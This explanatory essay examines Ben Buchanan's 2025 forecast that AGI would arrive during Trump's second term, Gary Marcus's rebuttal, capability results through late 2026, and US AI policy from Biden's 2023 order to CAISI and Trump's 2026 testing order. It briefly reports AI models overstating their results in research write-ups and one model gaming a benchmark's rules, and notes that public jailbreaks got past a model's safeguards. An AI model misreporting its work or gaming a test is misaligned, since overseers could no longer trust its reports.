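# Ben Buchanan's account of the Biden White House's preparations for AGI

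## The interview and its forecast

Ben Buchanan is a scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence who worked in the White House throughout Joe Biden's presidency, most recently as special adviser on AI. On 4 March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he said on the journalist Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, and he explained how the Biden administration had prepared for it. Its main measures were an executive order of October 2023, which made AI companies give the government their safety test results; an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department; and export controls on the advanced chips that China needs to train AI models. Quotations from the interview below come from published responses to it, not from the Times's transcript.

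Buchanan earned his doctorate at King's College London and taught at Georgetown University before joining Biden's National Security Council, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. His early books were about hacking by states. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview recorded in late 2025, he said his conviction about AI formed between 2018 and 2020. Researchers were then establishing the "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its developers use more compute (computing power) to train it. In the summer of 2020, he argued in the journal Foreign Affairs that American policy should focus less on data and more on compute.

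Buchanan had approached Klein. In the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein gave two reasons for having him on: Buchanan had been at the centre of AI policy for years, and "He's not connected to an A.I. lab". On 30 May, however, Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025) named him as an adviser to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That autumn, in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an essay written with a former White House colleague, Buchanan himself disclosed that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies including Anthropic. He repeated the disclosure to ChinaTalk. None of these sources gives a starting date, so Klein's description may well have been accurate in March, but by June a listener who had taken Buchanan for a disinterested witness had reason to reconsider.

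Critics have also objected to how he entered government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan under this arrangement while the government reimbursed the university. His research centre at Georgetown drew nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let funders shape policy from the inside. Buchanan says he followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The timing supports him somewhat, since he made his public case for compute before Anthropic existed, but it is a weaker defence of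 his AGI forecast, which came later.

### The forecast and the reasons for preparing

The episode lasted an hour and six minutes. According to the chapter times that The Ezra Klein Show published with the video, competition with China took up about a third of the episode, from 5:58 to 28:17. A discussion weighing AI safety against faster development took nearly 18 minutes, and two chapters on jobs took less than 12 in total. The chapter titled "Artificial General Intelligence" lasted under two minutes. So most of the conversation took the forecast as its starting point and dealt with the consequences.

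Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". The definition in Klein's notes is stricter: a system that can *beat* humans at almost any such task. Both definitions require breadth, so a model that could prove theorems but not run a research project would meet neither.

Accounts of his timing differ slightly. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, a summary of the episode, reports that he expected AGI within a few years, probably during Trump's second term, which ends on 20 January 2029. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, wrote that Buchanan expected "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. Buchanan used the two terms more or less interchangeably in the interview, so the second account allows about a year more. At the end of 2025, he told ChinaTalk that he still saw no sign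 of progress slowing. He cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices (a basic operation in training AI), as the best evidence yet of AI speeding up the development of its successors.

Buchanan was less definite about what to do. When Klein pressed him on the lack of a plan for something so large and so near, he asked for "intellectual humility" and said that one could extrapolate a trend without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He was also modest about the administration's role, saying that his colleagues "were building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they had left (excerpted in a forum post, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*).

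Buchanan's first reason for preparing was that he expected AGI to bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and he thought it fundamental to American security that the United States stay ahead. For example, a spy agency that steals a large amount of data normally lacks the analysts to read it. An advanced model could go through all of it at once, and could also help break into the networks that hold it.

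That makes the laboratories a target. Buchanan complained to Klein that people at San Francisco house parties talked too freely about AI work that foreign intelligence services would like to know about. In his essay with Collins, he explains that a thief would want the model weights, which are the numbers that encode a trained model, and the algorithmic tricks that get more out of each chip. Stealing the weights would spare the thief the cost of training, while the tricks would be most valuable to a country short of chips, as China is.

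He also warned of "a fundamental encroachment on rights from the widespread unchecked use of A.I.", a danger that comes from governments and companies at home as much as from rivals abroad. He had less to offer on jobs. Klein told him that labour economists did not know what to do about AI and that somebody in the White House must have thought about it, but Marketing AI Institute's summary contains few concrete answers.

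Buchanan's argument rests on who builds the technology. The Defense Department funded the early internet, the microprocessor and GPS, so the government understood them from the start. Private companies built modern AI largely by themselves. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it was probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost exclusively from the private sector. Marketing AI Institute's summary wrongly describes this as "zero government involvement". Buchanan and Collins acknowledge AI's roots in publicly funded science and limit their claim about the private sector to scaling it up. That is enough for the argument, because the officials who would have to make fast decisions about AI had little first-hand knowledge of it.

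### Gary Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), responded the next day in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He accepted Buchanan's definition and praised much of what Buchanan had said about security and rights, but he rejected the timing. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero".

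Marcus based his argument on four abilities that he thought any AGI must have and that the models of early 2025 lacked. It must apply abstract rules to new cases, however little they resemble its training data; reason reliably over abstractions; keep track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating (making things up); and understand complex syntax and meaning. As an example of the first, he noted that OpenAI's o1-mini failed to multiply very long numbers that any good calculator handles. He had drawn up the same list for a book published in 2001, and he argued that nobody had found a principled solution to any of the four problems in the quarter century since. He saw three possibilities: all the problems would be solved at once, some would be solved within two or three years while others took longer, or AGI was impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible.

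Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had left out the evidence against their view. OpenAI had intended its Orion project to produce GPT-5, but after delays it released the result as GPT-4.5, to mixed reviews. Elon Musk's Grok 3 was 15 times the size of its predecessor but had disappointed many. Industry figures such as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hinted that scaling up training alone was producing diminishing returns. Even admirers of OpenAI's Deep Research tool saw no originality in its reports. Marcus gave Buchanan some credit for the remark about humility, which he read as doubt about the timing. Klein then wrote to him that Buchanan had more likely meant doubt about policy, and Marcus added a note conceding that Klein might be right.

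Other sceptics questioned the motives for believing in imminent AGI. Dave Karpf, writing the same month, found it suspiciously convenient that a miracle was forecast just as American institutions were failing, and noted that industry insiders have personal and professional reasons for optimism. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which cites the interview, argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. Both criticisms are fair reasons for caution, though neither is evidence for or against the forecast itself. Karpf's has some force against Buchanan, who went on to advise Anthropic.

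### The forecast against the results of late 2026

Later results have undercut Marcus's evidence that progress was stalling. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on a set of abstract visual puzzles of the same name. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on that set in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The omissions Marcus complained of were real in March 2025, but GPT-4.5 turned out to be a poor guide to later progress. His narrower point about scaling is harder to settle, because test scores don't measure how much of the gain came from bigger training runs and how much from new methods.

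Marcus's prediction about originality has failed in mathematics. He wrote that AI was "a long, long, long way" from matching the originality of top scientists, and that it would not replace the best humans in a few years. Nineteen months later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof contains a completely new construction. Marcus could reply that solving problems does not replace mathematicians. Twenty-five Fields medallists said something similar in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), which called solved problems only a proxy for understanding.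 But they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, and Marcus had said that originality itself was far off.

The results for the four missing abilities are more mixed. Generalising to unfamiliar cases has improved a lot. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its interactive environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A system that generalised as freely as Marcus requires should not depend so much on the setup.

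AI models can now plainly do long abstract reasoning, so the open question in Marcus's second item is whether they do it reliably. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. That is a low rate of withdrawal, but the number of errors could be higher, since fewer than half of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. The third item, invented or inaccurate statements, still holds, as the next experiment shows. None of these results directly tests the fourth, complex syntax and meaning.

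The best evidence on Marcus's side comes from AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are hard to interpret.

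Models do much better when someone else has defined the problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a test from July 2026, had three models try to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to a fixed accuracy. Claude Fable 5 set a record but also gamed the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a larger step, in which one model carried out the later stages of another's training from a loosely specified prompt. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates no model in that family as "High" for self-improvement, and Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened.

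AI in late 2026 is far more capable than Marcus's examples suggested it would be, but it has not been shown to do "almost any cognitive task". That unevenness roughly matches his own middle scenario, and it is also what one would expect on the way to AGI in 2028 if Buchanan is right. Neither man's forecast period has ended. Marcus's two to three years run out between March 2027 and March 2028, and Buchanan's date is at least ten months after that. The pace since March 2025 seems to favour Buchanan's method of extending the trend line, but nobody has shown that the trend will reach open-ended research in time.

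### A second forecast, on hacking

Buchanan's own field is cyber operations, and he made a prediction about it that can already be partly checked. He told ChinaTalk that AI would get better at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that let an intruder in) and at exploiting them, at roughly the same rate. He thought this could favour defenders in the long run. If a machine could find every flaw in a program, developers would use it before release, and attackers would have little left to find. But he expected "a substantial transition period" first, partly because too few organisations follow even the basic security practices they already know about.

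The transition has arrived. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figures do not count those separately.

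Buchanan deserves only moderate credit for this half of the forecast. Before he spoke, Anthropic had described a hacking campaign, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key steps by itself. His emphasis on neglected basics was more telling, and the British findings support it.

The optimistic half of Buchanan's forecast is still a hope, though companies have begun to act on it. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities first. That head start lasts only until attackers get something comparable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag of freely downloadable models at about half a year, and the British agency found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly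 resold access to closed ones. Many organisations take longer than half a year to repair old software. Buchanan never said how long the transition would last, so a bad autumn for defenders does not refute him, but the attack figures do not yet show any sign of an advantage for them.

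## The 2023 executive order and whether it asked enough

The Biden administration's main domestic measure on AI was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies. One section imposed duties on companies, and the argument over whether Biden did enough depends largely on what that section required.

### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to. The term meant a large general-purpose model that was good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become good at them. Each company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights against theft and sabotage.

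The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and describe what it had done in response. Until the government published guidance on testing, the company had to include the results of any tests it had run on whether the model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or help non-state groups get biological weapons.

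The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need

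6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line. A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it could tell in advance whether it would have to report.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

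The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay under the threshold and still produce a model as dangerous as one above it. The order partly addressed this by treating its thresholds as temporary and telling the Commerce Department to set and update its own.

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. Commerce explained in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how easily an enemy could disable them. That reasoning supports requiring companies to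 provide information. It would be much harder to use it to justify a power to forbid a release, and the reporting section contained no such power, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

On 26 January 2024, just before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed that September would have required quarterly reports on the past quarter and on plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop. The reports were to be confidential, so outsiders would have learned little from them directly.

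In the interview, Klein summed up Buchanan's account as "Everything is voluntary", adding that the administration had only asked for "a sharing of safety data". He was wrong about the reporting duty. Under the order, Commerce "shall require" the reports, which covered security and computing clusters as well as safety. But Klein was right that the order barely restrained anyone. It did not require companies to delay a model or make it safer. The reporting section did not require them to run any tests either, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to send.

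### The memorandum and the hiring drive

Biden's second major directive dealt with the government's own use of AI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he was "deathly afraid" of repeating the history of the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans learned to use properly at the start of the Second. He feared that American companies might invent advanced AI while another country's armed forces made better use of it.

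Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. It gave the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group then had to recommend changes to procurement rules, including ways for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. Agencies also had to revise their hiring policies and train their existing staff.

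The memorandum was more tentative about the security of AI laboratories. It set a government policy of protecting the industry from foreign spies and giving companies "appropriate Government assistance". In practice, intelligence officials had to review whether their priorities covered threats to the AI industry and list the most likely ways for a foreign power to disrupt its supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods. Officials would have learned more about the threat from these steps, but a laboratory worried about its model weights would have got little immediate help.

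The memorandum also came very late. Biden signed it 88 days before leaving office, and most of its deadlines were 90 days or longer, so the earliest of these fell on 22 January 2025, two days after he left. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the memorandum had given agencies "a lot of top cover and direction", but that he and his colleagues "were all out by January".

Recruitment was a priority for Buchanan in his later White House work. He told ChinaTalk that the administration had hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to strengthen the government's ability to deal with AI. Official counts are much lower. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reported in November 2024 that the hiring drive had brought in over 250 AI practitioners in a year (OPM (2024)). An earlier White House update, covered in Federal News Network's *White House says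 agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, set a goal of 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025. Buchanan may have been counting a wider range of jobs, but he gave no breakdown, so the official figure seems safer to use.

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements that it checked. But Bennett reported for TIME in spring 2025, in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that most of the new recruits soon lost their jobs. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had dismissed thousands of employees on probation or fixed-term contracts, and recently hired technologists were easy to remove. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that a tenth were left. That is one person's estimate,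 and she had resigned from the Trump administration after 23 days, but other former officials gave TIME a similar account.

Losing these people may have damaged preparations for AGI less than one would expect from the numbers. Bennett's examples of their work include shortening Social Security waiting times, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care. This work was useful and gave agencies some experience with AI, but it had little to do with the dangers Buchanan described to Klein.

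### What Trump ended and what he kept

Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 Biden actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The statement of purpose in that document criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. The order required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, rather than automatically cancelling all of it, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of the new aim. It also required an action plan within 180 days.

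The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, contained over 90 policy actions, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. The summary in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) shows that it kept much of Biden's agenda. The plan called for research on how models work and how to keep them under human control, government evaluation of frontier models for help with weapons and hacking, high-security data centres, recruitment of top AI researchers and tougher enforcement of chip export controls. It also told officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. These were tasks for the government, however, and the plan did not restore developers' duty to report.

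The National Security Memorandum lasted longer than the order. Before the handover, LawAI, a legal research institute, had pointed out that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over from one president to the next. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and in late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he didn't know the status of his own. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

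The new memorandum keeps both of Buchanan's aims. Defence and intelligence agencies have 120 days to change their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. They must also offer partnerships to AI companies that want help with security, and the new memorandum is more concrete about this help than the old one. It can include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, protecting data centres and countering "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

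The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by accusing Biden's memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The charge about suppliers is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's text, which called for access to a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. The charge about ideology presumably refers to its many provisions on human rights, civil rights and bias. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The replacement still requires agencies to respect both and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for doing so. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an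 AI system that the armed forces depend on, which gives the government more power over its suppliers than Biden sought.

### Whether the measures matched the forecast

Buchanan had told Klein that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Klein complained that the policies Buchanan could name were too modest for that prospect, and he found it hard to reconcile with the "calm, measured tone" of their conversation. The previous section describes Buchanan's answers about a foundation and the missing "14-point plan." Buchanan added that officials must have "some understanding" of what they are doing and why before they act. He made an exception for chip controls, which he thought were worth having early whatever happened next. Otherwise, his team had tried to build institutions so that its successors could decide on regulation as the technology arrived.

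Klein's correction to Marcus matters because it leaves the mismatch between Buchanan's expectations and the modest measures unexplained. Marcus first thought Buchanan was expressing doubt about when AGI would arrive, which would have largely explained the measures. On Klein's reading, Buchanan was fairly confident that AGI was coming and unsure only about what to do.

Some people who discussed the interview online wanted far more drastic action, such as nationalising the laboratories or banning their work. One commenter doubted that AGI was near but argued that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify decisive steps. A government can reasonably prepare for a disaster that it thinks unlikely, but officials would still have to decide which drastic step to take. Nationalisation would put the technology in the hands of a government that Buchanan said had little experience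 of it, and an American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein, asked the more practical question of what taking AGI seriously would mean.

Marcus feared the opposite mistake, that policies such as chip controls and huge investments in infrastructure relied too heavily on the assumption that large language models would soon lead to AGI. He was disappointed that the two men hardly mentioned research into alternatives. Biden's memorandum did tell the National Science Foundation to use an existing pilot scheme to give universities and independent researchers access to computing power, and the foundation expanded the scheme under Trump. The scheme could support the kind of work Marcus wants, though neither president made alternatives to language models a priority.

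The AI Now Institute argues that under both Biden and Trump the government was the industry's "chief enabler", using investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate to push American companies ahead. Biden's documents give this some support. The memorandum called for faster permits for data centres, easier visas for AI specialists and public investment in AI, while the reporting duty required little of companies beyond paperwork. The 2023 order doesn't support the opposite accusation, made by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and raised by Klein in the interview, that the administration was trying to control AI too tightly. It set up no licensing system for models, and a start-up that trained below the threshold and owned no giant cluster had nothing to report. Andreessen's complaint makes more sense as a fear of what might come later, since a government that knows who is training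 what is better placed to start restricting it.

### The railway argument

Buchanan told Klein that safety regulation had been good for the early railway industry, a point Marcus singled out for praise. Presumably people are more willing to travel and ship goods by train when they trust that the train will arrive. Vice President JD Vance had argued nearly the opposite three weeks earlier, at an AI summit in Paris. He said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

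The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because Vance was objecting to excessive rules and Buchanan was defending useful ones. But the railway example supports stronger measures than Biden took. In 1893, Congress required American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, which directly made trains safer. The 2023 order was more like requiring a railway to give the government the results of any brake tests it chose to run. That might eventually have led to better brakes, but it can't have had the same effect on safety or public trust by itself.

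The administration has since moved somewhat away from the position in Vance's speech. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more "custodial stance" in the June 2026 memorandum and in the testing order Trump signed three days earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the testing order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump revoked, but the testing order relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing.

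### An order that a successor could revoke in a day

Uncertainty about the right rules was a good reason to avoid writing detailed ones, but a much weaker reason to leave the reporting duty in an executive order. Officials who are unsure what a dangerous model will look like need information from developers most. A law could have fixed the duty to report while letting Commerce adjust the thresholds, as the order did. The next administration could revoke the order on its first day, which made it a weak foundation. That risk was obvious in advance, since Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke it.

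Buchanan's better defence is that Congress would probably not have passed such a law. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved bills to authorise a centre for evaluating AI systems, give researchers access to computing power and support teaching about AI in schools. None of these required AI developers to report anything. In January 2026 the committee was still describing what the bills would do if enacted, and members had had to reintroduce the one on computing power. A bipartisan House task force produced 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024, when Biden had only weeks left in office. If Congress could not pass the committee's bills, it was unlikely to make reporting compulsory. That justifies using an order in 2023 rather than waiting, but it would not justify failing to seek a permanent law at the same time.

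State legislatures have since shown that lawmakers can write disclosure rules without knowing exactly what is coming. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

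These laws replace only part of what Trump revoked. They make more information public than Biden's confidential reports did, and Illinois's audits go beyond anything in the 2023 order. But the order also covered planned training runs and the location of computing clusters, which would have given the government earlier warning than a published framework or a report after something has gone wrong. The state laws are also not secure. In December 2025, the White House (2025) ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models. If the commission adopts one, it would override any conflicting state laws.

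## The AI Safety Institute and government testing of models

On The Ezra Klein Show, Klein pressed Buchanan on how little the Biden administration had asked of AI companies. Buchanan replied that his team had built institutions like the AI Safety Institute to prepare the next team, "whether it was us or someone else", to manage the technology. This is one of the easier parts of his account to check, because Trump's officials kept the institute and in June 2026 had to decide whether a newly released model was too dangerous to leave in public use.

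### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director. Her interviewer at *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, expected the institute to be the foundation for much of the country's policy and guidance on AI safety.

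The institute was supposed to give the government its own expertise. In late 2025, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies still held most of the technical knowledge about advanced AI and that the government was "playing catch-up". The 2023 order made companies hand over the results of tests they had chosen to run. The institute could run its own tests and might find something a company had missed or never looked for, but it first needed the model, which only the developer could supply.

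The AI Safety Institute got access to models through voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and they covered no other frontier developers.

In one of the first tests under this arrangement, the American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested how well the model could help with biological research, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards held up. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked in most cases. Other models of the time had the same weakness. The institutes published the findings in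 November 2024, about a month after Anthropic had released the model. They had no authority to delay the release or require Anthropic to fix the safeguards first.

### From AISI to CAISSI

Kelly left in February 2025. News reports that month said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, a serious threat to an institute that was barely a year old. It survived, however, and kept some of its best people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which also paid for most of Buchanan's old research centre.)

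In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a remark that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted the following year. CAISI continued to manage agreements with American developers and test their models. It also tested foreign models, and published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

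The administration's interest in testing grew after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Platformer wrote that the result looked "awfully similar" to the system under Biden, which seems right as far as voluntary testing goes. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without explanation.

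The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials, which the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) released on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. There are good reasons to withhold particular findings, such as a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks, which could help an attacker. Those reasons hardly apply to a general comparison of Chinese and American models. Budd wanted CAISI to work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and to publish what it could.

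CAISI also kept losing its directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

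The centre also had little money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counted $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year government loan, and put the British budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on testing models that mostly come from the United States. Transformer also noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because its findings may have stayed confidential.

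Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). By 12 October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That day, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre.

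On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, so the details are uncertain, but it fits the earlier account. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre would have more influence if the president's staff listened to it, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its results if they never saw them.

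### The 2026 testing order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role in testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI by name. The process has four steps:

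1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and decide how high a score makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
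4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their own defences before the model spreads further.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, which supports the shorter period because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

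Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and the clearinghouse could presumably use the testers' findings. The order gives nobody the power to stop a model's release, and it states that nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, whereas the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-copying. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would therefore not qualify. However, the new threshold measures what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it.

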